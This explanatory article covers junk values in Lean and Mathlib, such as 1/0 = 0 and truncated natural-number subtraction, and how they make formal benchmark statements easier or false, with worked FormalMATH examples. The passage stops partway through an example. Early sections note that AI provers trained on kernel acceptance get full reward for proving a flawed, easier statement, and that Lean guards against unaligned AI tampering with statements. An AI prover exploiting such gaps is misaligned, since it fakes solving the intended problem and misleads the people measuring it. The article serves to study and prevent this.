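# Junk values in Lean and Mathlib: how default results for undefined operations make formal statements easier than intended

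## Why Lean gives every operation a value, even where mathematics gives none

Lean is a proof assistant. It combines a programming language, in which people write mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs, with software that checks the proofs. Leonardo de Moura launched the project at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to Lean's reference manual. A large community maintains Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Almost every person or machine that states a theorem about real numbers, integrals or groups in Lean uses Mathlib's definitions.

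Some of the definitions surprise newcomers. For real numbers, 1/0 equals 0; for natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0; and the integral of a function that has no integral is also 0. These choices are deliberate, and Lean's users have argued over them for years. They don't make Lean's logic inconsistent, but they can change the meaning of a theorem if its author overlooks them.

### Statements, proofs and the kernel

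Every expression in Lean has a type, which specifies what kind of object it is. The numeral 3 can have type ℕ (the natural numbers, which in Lean start at 0), ℤ (the integers) or ℝ (the reals). A function from reals to reals has type ℝ → ℝ. Propositions are also types, and a proof of a proposition is an object of that type. Functions can therefore take proofs as inputs, just as they can take numbers.

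A theorem in Lean consists of a formal statement, which is written in Lean's language and is meant to express an informal problem, followed by a proof. Users mostly write proofs with tactics, which are commands that build a proof object step by step. A small program called the kernel then checks the finished object against the formal statement. The kernel does nothing else, as Lean's manual explains, so a bug in a tactic cannot get a false theorem accepted.

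The kernel has no access to the informal problem. According to Lean's manual, a check is meaningful only "if one believes the formal theorem statement corresponds to its intended informal meanings". For cases the manual lists as high-risk, such as prize competitions and unaligned AI, Lean's strictest procedure keeps the statements and proofs in separate files. Someone writes the formal statements in a trusted environment, with a placeholder for each proof, and a tool called comparator checks the submitted proofs against that file. This stops a prover from tampering with a statement, but it doesn't detect a statement that was wrong from the start.

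Whether the kernel accepts a proof is also a convenient training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. For a prover, an AI system that searches for Lean proofs, the task is a formal statement and each attempt is a candidate proof. The reward is typically 1 if the kernel accepts the proof and 0 if it does not, so nobody has to read the proofs, and a fluent but faulty argument gets no reward. But the kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement, so if that statement is easier than the informal problem, a proof of it still gets the full reward.

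### Total functions

In Mathlib, division on the reals has type ℝ → ℝ → ℝ, so it takes any two real numbers and returns a real number. On paper, division is a partial function, with no value when the denominator is 0. But an ordinary Lean function of this type must be total, meaning it returns a value for every input. Mathlib's contributors therefore had to choose a value for 1/0, and they chose 0. An operation's natural domain is the set of inputs for which ordinary mathematics defines it, and a junk value is the default result outside that domain.

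Lean's division on the natural numbers has no separate case for division by zero. The rule in *Init.Data.Nat.Div.Basic* sets x / y to (x − y) / y + 1 if y is positive and no larger than x, and to 0 otherwise. The second case makes 2/5 equal 0, which is the correct whole-number quotient, and it also makes 5/0 equal 0.

The proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) also sets the inverse of 0 to 0 on the reals, and its library documentation describes this as a convenient choice. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, reports the same convention for Isabelle/HOL and its relatives. In Agda's standard library, division instead requires evidence that the divisor is nonzero.

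### What the other designs cost

Lean's type system, like Agda's, could make division take a, b and a proof that b ≠ 0 as inputs, and then nobody could write 1/0. Paulson traces the idea to AUTOMATH, Nicolaas de Bruijn's early proof checker. Mathlib has a similar operator, `/ₚ`, whose denominator must come packaged with its inverse. In *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*, Boldt (2025) complained to the Lean community about junk values, and Jireh Loreaux suggested trying to write 1/((2/3) + (4/5)) with that operator. Doing so requires evidence that 3, 5 and 2/3 + 4/5 are all nonzero. Loreaux's own version needed preparatory code to handle the numerals and still had a small proof in the middle of the fraction.

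Such terms are also hard to manipulate. Suppose a goal contains a divided by b, with a proof h of b ≠ 0 as the third input, and the user knows that b = c. Lean's rewriting tactic, `rw`, tries to replace b with c. But h is still a proof of b ≠ 0, and division by c needs a proof of c ≠ 0, so the new expression does not type-check. `rw` then fails with an error that the "motive" (the goal with a gap where b stood) is not type correct. In *Opaque junk values for partial functions*, a thread that Voss began in 2023, Patrick Johnson warned that users would meet this error constantly if more functions took proofs as inputs.

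The experience of Agda's users, who have worked with proof-carrying division, partly supports the warning. Daggitt (2021) reported in *Numeric ops with non-zero proofs* that a user who divided by something like gcd(m, n) then had to pass the proof by hand, even when it was already in scope. Equational reasoning was "very finicky" because Agda also required a proof that the quotient didn't depend on the evidence of nonzeroness. Daggitt proposed that Agda find the evidence itself and ignore it when comparing two quotients, and the library now defines division that way. Better engineering can therefore make proof-carrying division easier to use. Lean already avoids the second problem by treating any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, but `rw` still fails because b appears in the type of h.

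Division could also return an optional real, which is either `some r` for a real number r or `none`. Bhavik Mehta sketched this in *37*, a thread that Buzzard began in 2020. One advantage is that "if a/a = a then a = 1" becomes a theorem, whereas it is false with Lean's actual division because 0/0 = 0. But Jason Rute pointed out that optional values would spread to every operation that might receive a quotient. For example, rounding r/r down to a natural number and adding 1 would give an optional natural number. Some of the nonsense would also remain. Since `none` equals `none`, one could still prove that some real number a satisfies 1/a = 1/(a + a). Mathlib has an optional subtraction for the natural numbers, which Mario Carneiro judged strictly worse to work with because the user still has to carry the same hypotheses around and rewriting hardly works.

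Another option for subtraction is to let the difference of two natural numbers be an integer. Johan Commelin wished for this in Buzzard's thread, with a separate symbol for truncated subtraction, which returns 0 when the true result would be negative. But Lean's minus sign is set up for inputs and an output of the same type, and changing that would complicate the notation for everybody. It would also inconvenience people who want a natural number. Sébastien Gouëzel gave the example of a Mathlib theorem that there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ compositions of n, the ways to write n as an ordered sum of positive integers. At n = 0, truncated subtraction gives 2⁰ = 1, which is right because the empty sum counts, whereas an integer exponent of −1 would give one half. An author who wants the integer can write (k : ℤ) − n.

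Niels Voss suggested keeping functions total but hiding the junk value, so that 1 − 2 would be some natural number that nobody could identify. Gabriel Ebner answered that if all functions shared one hidden value, x/0 would provably equal the remainder of x modulo 0. With a different hidden value for each function, one could still prove things like (a/b)² + 1 > 0. Hiding the value would also lose theorems that hold because the value is 0. By the end of the discussion, Voss agreed that 0 was probably the best available choice for subtraction.

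### What the value 0 buys

Buzzard's standard example of such a theorem is (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c. In a textbook it needs a guard, a hypothesis that keeps an input inside the natural domain, in this case c ≠ 0. Mathlib can omit the guard because the usual proof applies when c ≠ 0, and the equation becomes 0 = 0 + 0 when c = 0. Zero is the only constant that works, because if x/0 were always some number v, the law at c = 0 would require v = v + v, which forces v = 0.

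In Voss's thread, Kyle Miller noted another way to derive 0⁻¹ = 0. Suppose x · x⁻¹ · x = x for every x, and inverting twice always returns the original number. Write y for 0⁻¹. Then y⁻¹ = 0, so y = y · y⁻¹ · y = 0.

When a theorem drops a hypothesis such as `x ≠ 0`, its users no longer have to prove it. For example, the Mathlib commit *drop some `x ≠ 0`, use `division_ring`* removed hypotheses that had become unnecessary once 0⁻¹ = 0 held in division rings, which are like fields except that multiplication need not commute.

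The change-of-variables formula for integrals is a more consequential example. For a set s and a map f, it equates the integral of g over the image f(s) with the integral over s of |det f′(x)| · g(f(x)). Mathlib's version assumes that s is measurable and that f is differentiable and injective on s, but it assumes nothing about g. If g is not integrable on f(s), both sides take the junk value 0, so the equation still holds.

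Axel Boldt found this unsettling and asked whether one integral could be 0 because it does not exist, while the other exists and happens to be 0. Gouëzel agreed that the formula alone leaves the question open, and that a sanely organised library should settle it with a companion theorem. Mathlib has one immediately before the formula: g is integrable on f(s) exactly when |det f′(x)| · g(f(x)) is integrable on s. So either both integrals exist or neither does. A reader who wants the textbook theorem has to read both results, which is a real but modest drawback of the convention.

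### Why 1/0 = 0 does not prove 1 = 0

Most people who see 1/0 = 0 for the first time expect it to produce a contradiction. They reason that multiplying both sides by 0 gives 1 on the left, because multiplying by 0 undoes dividing by 0, and 0 on the right, so 1 = 0.

The faulty step is the cancellation, which uses the law a · a⁻¹ = 1. *Division (semi)rings and (semi)fields*, Mathlib's page on the subject, states that this law still requires a ≠ 0, so using it here would require a proof that 0 ≠ 0. Without the law, the left side is 0 · 0, and the equation is 0 = 0.

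Wayne (2018), in *1/0 = 0*, examines a series of arguments that setting 1/0 = 0 leads to a contradiction, and finds the same gap in most of them. The field axioms cover addition and multiplication and give every element except 0 an inverse, but they do not mention division. Defining a/b as a times the inverse of b leaves a/0 undefined. Setting a/0 = 0 does not give 0 an inverse, since 0 × 0 is 0, not 1. A subtler objection comes from calculus, where sin(x)/x tends to 1 as x approaches 0, yet sin(0)/0 is now 0. But a function's limit at a point need not equal its value there, so the extended function is simply discontinuous at 0.

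Wayne admits in a footnote that answering objections one by one does not show that every future objection will fail. Paulson's more general argument uses the function d(a, b) that equals the ordinary quotient when b ≠ 0 and equals 0 when b = 0. This function is unusual but well-defined, and every theorem about Lean's division is a theorem about d. If such theorems led to a contradiction, replacing each d by its definition would give a contradiction in the ordinary theory of the real numbers. Logicians call such a definition conservative, meaning that it proves nothing new about statements that do not contain the new symbol.

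Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and an advocate of Lean, makes much the same argument in his July 2020 blog post *Division by zero in type theory: a FAQ*. Lean's slash denotes a function that agrees with mathematical division wherever mathematical division is defined, and using the same symbol for both is a notational choice. Mathlib's documentation refers confused beginners to the post.

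Fermat's Last Theorem shows why conservativity matters in practice. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Its formal statement needs addition, powers and inequalities, but no division or subtraction. The proof goes through elliptic curves and modular forms and is full of quotients. If one of the denominators is 0 and nobody has noticed, the kernel checks the step against Lean's definition, in which the quotient is 0, and rejects the proof if the next line doesn't follow. If the whole proof passes, the theorem is still true despite the zero denominator, because one could expand every quotient into its two cases (zero or nonzero denominator) and obtain a proof of the same statement without division.

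A respondent on the Rocq forum gave the general form of this argument after Tiwari, in *Division and Mod by 0*, asked why a library should contain a lemma like a/0 = 0. A formula without division keeps its conventional meaning whatever its proof uses. A formula with division also keeps its meaning as long as it never divides by zero, which the author has to ensure, just as on paper.

The protection does not extend to the formal statement. With all terms on one side, Fermat's Last Theorem for n = 3 says that c³ − (a³ + b³) = 0 has no positive solution in the natural numbers. Lean users know a counterexample, which Srinivas (2023) quotes from Oliver Nash in *junk values*: 12³ − (10³ + 9³) = 0. The true difference is 1728 − 1729 = −1, but Lean's truncated subtraction on the natural numbers gives 0.

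### Should the library enforce domains?

Shreyas Srinivas responded by asking why Lean does not require a proof that the second number is no larger than the first. Programmers expect a compiler to reject a bad call before the program runs. Srinivas argued that a separate theorem about good behaviour is a poor substitute, because no one has to write it. Lean's own library for programmers often provides several versions of an operation on collections. One requires a proof that the input is good, another returns an optional value, and sometimes a third panics on a bad input, which in Lean normally means that it reports an error and continues with a junk value.

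Reid Barton has made the same argument for mathematics. In Buzzard's thread, Barton argued that anyone who writes n − 1 will almost always need to know that it is one less than n, since otherwise any number would do. Barton added that the proof of n ≥ 1 is easiest to find when writing the expression, and that later automation can use the proof if the function takes it as an input. Carneiro replied that log(n − 1) needs n > 1, and that a separate hypothesis n ≥ 1 would clutter every theorem about subtraction. In 2023 Barton still thought Mathlib's received wisdom on the matter was wrong.

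Buzzard's view was once closer to Barton's than to Carneiro's. In 2020 he asked for a "mathematician's subtraction" that would take a proof of b ≤ a, which Lean would find using a tactic he called `schoolkid`. He complained that automation would not prove a − b + b = a, which mathematicians treat as obvious. By 2023, in Srinivas's thread, he was advising mathematicians never to rely on the particular junk value, because they should never call a function outside its natural domain. That is sound advice for stating a theorem, but some of the library's own theorems depend on the junk value. For example, (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c holds at c = 0 only because the junk value is 0.

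Nash called the advantage of junk values an empirical observation, and said the best explanation is that they let authors defer proofs. If a function's type requires a proof that the input is valid, the author must supply it immediately. With a total function, the author can write the expression first and prove that the input is valid later, when that fact is needed. Miller added that mathematicians prove many things about a definition after writing it, and that the expected proofs fail if the definition is wrong. Commelin said that somebody has to write those proofs in Mathlib, in answer to the complaint that nobody is obliged to. Theorems there depend on other theorems, down to the basic ones that show each definition behaves as intended.

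This is a convincing defence of a library, but it is much less reassuring about a single formal statement that someone writes for a benchmark or a training set. No later theorem depends on such a statement, so no later proof fails when a junk value gets into it. Mehta described the danger in a reply to Boldt: Lean will not accept an incorrect proof, but it will accept a correct proof of a dubious statement.

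## The junk values to know, and the condition that excludes each

Keeping junk values out of a formal statement requires recognising the operations that return them. The table lists those most likely to appear in competition problems and textbook theorems. If a simple condition on the inputs describes an operation's natural domain, the last column gives that condition as the guard. Otherwise, it gives Mathlib's name for the required property.

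| Operation | Where it leaves its natural domain | Value returned | Guard or predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a - b` in ℕ | a < b | 0 | `b ≤ a` |
| `a / b` in ℕ, ℤ, ℚ, ℝ or ℂ | b = 0 | 0 | `b ≠ 0` |
| `a % b` (remainder) in ℕ or ℤ | b = 0 | a | `b ≠ 0` |
| `z.toNat` (integer to natural number) | z < 0 | 0 | `0 ≤ z` |
| `Nat.divisors n` | n = 0 | the empty set | `n ≠ 0` |
| `√x` in ℝ | x < 0 | 0 | `0 ≤ x` |
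| `Real.log x` | x ≤ 0 | 0 at x = 0; log(−x) for x < 0 | `0 < x` |
| `Real.arcsin x` | x < −1 or x > 1 | −π/2 below −1; π/2 above 1 | `-1 ≤ x` and `x ≤ 1` |
| `riemannZeta s` | s = 1 | (γ − log 4π)/2, about −0.977 | `s ≠ 1` |
| `deriv f x` | f has no derivative at x | 0 | `DifferentiableAt ℝ f x` |
| `∫ x, f x ∂μ` | f is not integrable | 0 | `Integrable f μ` |
| `∑' i, f i` (infinite sum) | the sum does not converge unconditionally | 0 | `Summable f` |
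| `∏' i, f i` (infinite product) | the product does not converge unconditionally | 1 | `Multipliable f` |
| `sSup s` (supremum) in ℝ | s is empty or has no upper bound | 0 | `s.Nonempty` and `BddAbove s` |
| `Set.ncard s`, `Nat.card α` (number of elements) | s or α is infinite | 0 | `s.Finite`, `Finite α` |
| `Module.finrank K V` (dimension) | V is infinite-dimensional | 0 | `FiniteDimensional K V` |

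The entries for ℕ and ℤ follow the *Natural Numbers* and *Integers* sections of the Lean Language Reference. The examples in *Natural Numbers* include 8 − 20 = 0 and 5 % 0 = 5. The entries for arithmetic, the square root and the logarithm deserve the most attention. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five collections of Lean problems and wrote automatic checks for these operations.

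Some junk values are harder to change than others. In a 2024 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, the record of the Lean community's discussions, Jireh Loreaux pointed out that Mathlib's definition of a field requires the inverse of 0 to be 0, so changing 1/0 on the reals would require changing that definition. Other values are choices that a later version of Mathlib could revise. In *Documenting lean pitfalls*, a thread that Voss began in 2025, Alex Meiburg called for an index of junk values and proposed a test file for Mathlib that would record many of them.

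### Results other than zero

Because most of the junk values are 0, some statements exclude the undefined case without an extra hypothesis. If `deriv f x = 3` holds, then f must be differentiable at x, since otherwise `deriv f x` would be 0. Likewise, a set whose `ncard` is 5 must be finite. The risky statements are those that 0 satisfies, such as "the derivative is 0" or "the set has at most ten elements".

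This reasoning fails for the logarithm. Mathlib's *Real logarithm* extends the function to negative numbers by log(−x) = log x, so log(−e) is 1, which looks like an ordinary result. The extension keeps log(xy) = log x + log y true for all nonzero x and y. The complex logarithm of −e is instead 1 + πi, because its imaginary part must be greater than −π and at most π. Mathlib's *The complex log function* therefore requires x ≥ 0 in its theorem that the two logarithms agree on a real number x. Mathlib's *Extended Nonnegative Real Logarithm* describes another version, for the nonnegative reals with ∞ added, where log 0 is −∞.

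Division also differs on that extended type, where 1/0 is ∞, although 0/0 is still 0. On the extended reals, which include both infinities, ∞ + (−∞) is −∞. An author therefore can't assume that the convention for ℝ carries over to a related type.

Some theorems about square roots need no guard because the junk values happen to agree, as they do in the law (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c. In Mathlib's *Square root of a real number*, the theorem that (√x)² = x requires 0 ≤ x, but the theorem that x/√x = √x has no hypothesis. For negative x, √x is 0 and x/√x is x/0, which is also 0, so both sides are equal.

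### Domains narrower than the textbook's

The alternating series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges to log 2, but Mathlib's `∑'` gives 0 for it. By default, `∑'` means an unconditional sum, one that does not depend on the order of the terms, and reordering this series can change its total. Mathlib's *Infinite sum and product in a topological monoid* uses this series as its example of a function with no sum in the default sense. The library can also take the limit of the partial sums in order, but the person writing the statement has to specify that explicitly.

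Mathlib's integral also returns 0 when the integral of the function's absolute value is infinite. For example, the improper integral of sin(x)/x over the positive reals is π/2, but Mathlib's integral returns 0 because the integral of |sin(x)/x| is infinite.

Some infinite products that textbooks call divergent do have a value in Mathlib. The product of infinitely many factors of 1/2 is 0, as a limit rather than a junk value, although many authors would say that it diverges to 0. The product of all the natural numbers is also 0, because the first factor is 0. `Multipliable` holds in both cases, so requiring it does not exclude them.

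*Differential Calculus*, a chapter of the textbook *Mathematics in Lean*, explains that `deriv` is 0 wherever the function is not differentiable. So `deriv` is 0 at x = 0 both for |x|, which has no derivative there, and for x², whose derivative there is 0. `HasDerivAt f c x` avoids the ambiguity because it asserts that the derivative of f at x exists and equals c.

Suprema can go wrong even when the author starts with a nonempty, bounded set. Floris van Doorn gave a striking example in Voss's thread, the expression `⨆ (x : ℝ) (_ : x < -3), x`. It looks like the supremum of the real numbers below −3, which is −3, but van Doorn proved that Lean's value is 0. Lean reads the expression as two nested suprema:

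1. For each real x, the inner supremum ranges over the proofs of x < −3.
2. If x is below −3, such a proof exists and the inner supremum is x.
3. If x is −3 or more, there is no proof, so the inner supremum is over an empty family and its value is 0.
4. The outer supremum then ranges over all the numbers below −3 together with 0, and the largest of these is 0.

Joseph Myers had warned in the same thread about the corresponding notation for infima. The problem is easy to miss because `⨅ i ∈ s, f i` is close to what a mathematician would write on paper.

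Mathlib has several similarly named functions for size. `Set.ncard` returns a natural number and gives 0 for an infinite set, so the set of even numbers gets the same result as the empty set. `Set.encard` returns an extended natural number and gives ∞. `Nat.card` and `ENat.card` differ in the same way for types. `Cardinal.mk` gives the cardinal number, so it distinguishes the size of ℕ from the size of ℝ. `Fintype.card` requires evidence that the type is finite, and Lean rejects it for ℕ. For vector spaces, `Module.finrank` gives 0 in infinite dimensions, while `Module.rank` gives the dimension as a cardinal.

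### Rounding and other unintended operations

In the natural numbers, 21/5 is 4, which is a rounded result, not a junk value. But an author who wanted 4.2 has still written the wrong statement, and the guard `b ≠ 0` doesn't fix it. The quotient `a / b` in ℕ equals the ordinary fraction only if b also divides a, which Lean writes as `b ∣ a`.

Mathlib's *Square root of integers* defines a function that rounds the square root of 2 to 1 and returns the junk value 0 for the square root of −1.

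Integer division needs a rule for negative numbers. Lean rounds down when the divisor is positive and up when it is negative, so that the remainder is never negative. Lean's *Quotient and remainder* lists these results:

- −12 / 7 = −2, with remainder 2
- 12 / (−7) = −1, with remainder 5
- −12 / (−7) = 2, with remainder 2

The last result will surprise most programmers, because C, which rounds towards zero, and Python, which rounds down, both give 1. Lean provides those conventions as `Int.tdiv` and `Int.fdiv`. Early versions of Lean rounded towards zero for `/` itself, so an old formal statement can mean something different today.

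Other types have their own arithmetic. `Fin 3` contains only 0, 1 and 2, and its addition wraps around, so 2 + 2 is 1. Buzzard reported in Voss's thread that newcomers regularly ask why Lean accepts this sum. Meiburg noted that division on the positive natural numbers rounds down, except that 1/5 is 1 because the type has no 0. Distance can also mislead, because in `Fin n → ℝ`, an obvious way to write n-dimensional space, the distance between two points is the largest difference between corresponding coordinates, not the Euclidean distance.

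### How Lean chooses the type of a numeral

The numeral 2 can be a natural number, an integer, a real number or an element of many other types in Lean, which infers the type from the context. If nothing else determines the type, the numeral is a natural number, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Numeric Literals*. An isolated `1/2` is therefore a quotient of natural numbers, and its value is 0.

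Lean's *Natural numbers* shows that the result of a subtraction depends on its context. On its own, `5 - 10` is 0, and Lean accepts `5 - 10 = 0` as a theorem, but `(5:Int) - 10` is −5. If `f` subtracts 1 from an integer, then `f (3 - 5)` is −3, because `f` expects an integer and Lean therefore treats 3 and 5 as integers.

The fallback to ℕ often causes trouble in exponents. Suppose x is real and someone writes `x ^ (1/2)` for its square root. The base does not determine the exponent's type, since a real number can have a natural, integer or real exponent. Mathlib defaults to a natural number, so the exponent is 0 and the expression is 1 for every x. Writing `x ^ (1/2 : ℝ)` gives the intended power. A decimal does not fall back to ℕ, but with no other information, Lean gives `0.5` the type `Float`, which is a floating-point number, not a real number.

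Lean's display does not always show the difference. Sabbir Rahman posted a proof in Voss's thread in which a hypothesis and the goal both appeared as `y ^ 3 = 10`, but Lean did not accept the hypothesis as a proof of the goal. The 3 was a natural number in the hypothesis and a real number in the goal.

### Where the type annotation goes

If n and k are natural numbers, an author who wants their true difference has to make Lean subtract in ℤ. An annotation `: ℤ` does this only in the right position. With n = 2 and k = 3, the possibilities are:

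| Expression | Where Lean subtracts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `n - k` | ℕ | 0 |
| `(n - k : ℤ)` | ℤ | −1 |
| `(n : ℤ) - k` | ℤ | −1 |
| `((n - k : ℕ) : ℤ)` | ℕ, then converts the result | 0 |
| `(↑(n - k) : ℤ)` | ℕ, then converts the result | 0 |

This happens because of how Lean processes arithmetic, which Lean's *Auxiliary elaboration functions* describes step by step. Lean first gathers nested operations such as +, − and / into a tree, including those inside parentheses. The leaves of the tree are variables, numerals and function calls. Lean then works out the types of the leaves, but delays the rule that would make bare numerals natural numbers. Next it looks for the largest type among those of the leaves and the type that the surrounding context expects. ℕ counts as smaller than ℤ because Lean can convert any natural number to an integer. Finally, Lean converts the leaves of smaller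 types to the largest type.

Lean inserts the conversions at the leaves, `n` and `k`, so `(n - k : ℤ)` subtracts integers. The arrow `↑` in the last row of the table also marks a conversion, but Lean processes the expression inside it separately, with no expected type, and therefore subtracts in ℕ first.

The same rule makes `1/2 + x` safe when x is real, because the numerals and x belong to one tree. But a function call ends the tree. If g takes natural numbers to integers and z is an integer, then `n - k` still truncates in `z + g (n - k)`, because g's input must be a natural number. Defining `d = n - k` as a natural number first causes the same problem, and annotating d later can't recover the lost sign.

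### The zeta function at 1, and other junk theorems

The Riemann zeta function has no value at s = 1, where it goes to infinity. Mathlib's construction assigns it a nonzero value there as a side effect. An early version of Mathlib's *Definition of the Riemann zeta function* noted that its author had not yet worked out what the assigned value was.

The number comes from a division by zero inside the definition. Mathlib first constructs a function Λ₀ that is well-behaved everywhere and, away from s = 0 and s = 1, satisfies

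Λ₀(s) = π^(−s/2) Γ(s/2) ζ(s) + 1/s + 1/(1 − s).

It then obtains ζ(s) by solving this equation. At s = 1, the factor in front of ζ and the term 1/s are both 1. The last term is 1/0, which Lean evaluates as 0, so ζ(1) = Λ₀(1) − 1. Mathlib's *Asymptotics of ζ s as s → 1* computes this value from two limits. As s approaches 1, ζ(s) − 1/(s − 1) tends to Euler's constant γ ≈ 0.577, and a correction for the factor in front of ζ tends to −(γ + log 4π)/2. The two limits add up to (γ − log 4π)/2 ≈ −0.977.

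This number is not 0, which matters for the Riemann hypothesis. In Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, every zero of zeta must have real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at negative even integers. The statement also includes the guard s ≠ 1. If the junk value were 0 and the guard were missing, s = 1 would count as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal statement would be false even if the hypothesis is true.

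The formula for ζ(1) is also Theorem 9 in Reservoir's *Some Junk Theorems in Lean*, a collection of 14 machine-checked odd theorems by the logician James Hanson. Theorem 10 concerns Mathlib's optional subtraction, which avoids a junk value by returning `none` for 2 − 3. But Mathlib builds the extended natural numbers from the same optional type and uses `none` for ∞, so one can prove that 2 − 3 is ∞.

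Most of Hanson's other theorems have nothing to do with natural domains. Theorem 1, for instance, is that the third coordinate of a certain rational number is a bijection. Lean stores a rational number as a numerator, a denominator, a proof that the denominator is not 0, and a proof that the fraction is in lowest terms. The third coordinate is therefore a function that would turn a proof that the denominator is 0 into a proof of a falsehood. Neither kind of proof exists, so the function maps one empty type to another, which makes it a bijection. Hanson attributes the first ten theorems to particular definitions in Mathlib, and Theorem 11 to the way type theory treats propositions. The last two depend on design decisions specific to Lean, and Theorem 14 also needs an extra axiom and trust in Lean's compiler. An author is unlikely to write anything like Theorem 1 by accident, but can easily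 overlook an unguarded quotient or a subtraction in ℕ.

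## How a junk value changes what a statement says

An overlooked division or subtraction can make a formal statement easier than its author intended, make it false, change its answer, or do no harm. A reader can usually work out which by hand, without attempting a proof. The effect depends on the junk value, on whether the operation appears under "for all" or "there exists", and on whether it appears in a hypothesis or in the conclusion.

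### The rule for "for all" and "there exists"

Let f be a total function with natural domain D. Suppose that some inputs lie outside D and that f returns the same junk value j for each of them. Let P be a property of values of f, such as being nonzero.

"For all x, P(f(x))" covers the inputs in D, where it is the claim that the author intended. It also covers the inputs outside D, where f(x) is j and the claim is simply P(j). Both parts have to hold:

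(∀ x, P(f(x))) ⟺ (∀ x ∈ D, P(f(x))) and P(j)

"There exists x with P(f(x))" needs only one suitable input, which can come from inside D or from outside it:

(∃ x, P(f(x))) ⟺ (∃ x ∈ D, P(f(x))) or P(j)

P(j) does not mention x, so it is a single fact. If it is true, the "for all" statement keeps its intended meaning, but the "there exists" statement becomes trivial. If it is false, the "for all" statement is false whatever happens on D, and the "there exists" statement keeps its meaning. Reciprocals of real numbers, where j is 0, give an example of each case:

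| Formal statement | P(0) | Truth for nonzero x only | Truth in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| for all x, (1/x)² ≥ 0 | true | true | true |
| for all x, 1/x ≠ 0 | false | true | false |
| there exists x with 1/x = 0 | true | false | true |
| there exists x with 1/x = 5 | false | true | true |

So a missing guard can make a "for all" conclusion false but never easier to prove, and it can make a "there exists" conclusion easier to prove but never false. This holds as long as ordinary mathematics gives f no value outside D, which is true of 1/0 but not of 2 − 3, since that equals −1.

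If the property also involves x itself, each input outside D needs its own check. For example, n/n = 1 is true for every positive natural number n, but at n = 0 it becomes 0 = 1. Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati (2025) point out in *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* that Lean's theorem therefore requires 0 < n. The real logarithm also needs a separate check at each negative input, because its value there depends on the input.

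### Why the effects reverse inside a hypothesis

A theorem of the form "if H, then C" becomes easier to prove when H is stronger, because the proof may assume more, and harder when H is weaker. A junk value in H therefore has the opposite effect from the same junk value in C.

Suppose H is "for all x, P(f(x))" and P(j) is false. Then nothing satisfies H, and the theorem is vacuous, meaning that its hypotheses cannot all hold, so any conclusion follows. An example is problem 48 in FormalMATH, a collection of 5,560 problems in Lean. It concerns a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … in which, for every positive n, the sum of a_d over all divisors d of n is 2ⁿ. The sequence starts 2, 2, 6, 12, and the task is to prove that n divides aₙ for every positive n.

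The formal statement assumes the property for every natural number n, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that this includes n = 0. Every positive integer divides 0, but Lean's `Nat.divisors 0` is the empty set, so the sum on the left is 0. The right side is 2⁰ = 1. The hypothesis therefore includes the equation 0 = 1, so no sequence satisfies it, and a proof only has to apply the hypothesis to n = 0. The same proof would work if the conclusion were that n divides aₙ + 1.

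If H is "there exists x with P(f(x))" and P(j) is true, then H holds automatically, so "if H, then C" is true only if C is true on its own. A junk value can also make a hypothesis about one variable hold in unintended cases. "If √x = 0, then x = 0" is true for x ≥ 0, but in Lean every negative x also satisfies the hypothesis, so x = −4 is a counterexample.

The left side of an "if and only if" is the hypothesis in one direction and the conclusion in the other, so a junk value there can cause either kind of problem.

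### Subtraction, where the intended value exists

An author who writes 2 − 3 usually means −1, so the intended claim also covers inputs outside the natural domain of subtraction on ℕ. In Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 in ℕ, so a claim P about the difference becomes P(0) instead of P(−1), and P(0) may be easier to prove. A junk value can therefore make a "for all" conclusion easier. For example, "for all natural numbers a and b, a − b ≥ 0" is false if the subtraction is done in the integers, but it is a theorem in ℕ.

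The false counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, 12³ − (10³ + 9³) = 0, works this way. The true difference is −1, but Lean returns the junk value 0, so the equation holds in Lean. In Srinivas's thread, the whole Lean proof is `rfl`, which means both sides compute to the same value. Kyle Miller added a check that exposes the problem by proving in Lean that 12³ < 10³ + 9³, which would be false if the true difference were 0.

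In ℕ, `m - n = 0` means m ≤ n, so any positive a, b and c with c³ ≤ a³ + b³ would "refute" Fermat's Last Theorem, including a = b = c = 1. The larger numbers only make the trick harder to spot, because the two sides differ by 1.

If c is a positive natural number, `a - b = c` is true in ℕ exactly when it is true in ℤ, because neither 0 nor a negative number equals c. The same holds for `<`, `≤`, `>` and `≥`. The ℕ and ℤ versions can differ when c is 0, or when the statement does more arithmetic with the difference. For example, converting `a - b` to an integer and then taking its absolute value gives 0 for a = 3 and b = 5, instead of the intended 2. *FormalRx* (2026), a study of errors in autoformalization (the translation of informal mathematics into Lean by a model), warns that truncation is easy to overlook inside an absolute value. On paper, |a − b| equals |b − a|, so a reader has no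 reason to check which number is larger.

### A true inclusion that reverses

FormalMATH problem 5164 asks how two sets are related. M contains the numbers a² + 1 and N contains the numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, every element of M is also in N (take b = a + 2). N contains 1 as well, from b = 2, and M does not. The answer is that M is a proper subset of N, and the formal statement is

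`{x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1} ⊂ {x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5}`

Lean works from left to right, so it subtracts 4b from b² before it adds 5. For b = 1, 2 and 3 the difference is negative, and Lean replaces it by 0:

| b | b² − 4b in ℤ | b² − 4b + 5 in ℤ | b² − 4b in ℕ | b² − 4b + 5 in ℕ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | −4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | −3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
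| 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 17 | 12 | 17 |

The sets are therefore:

- M = {2, 5, 10, 17, 26, …}
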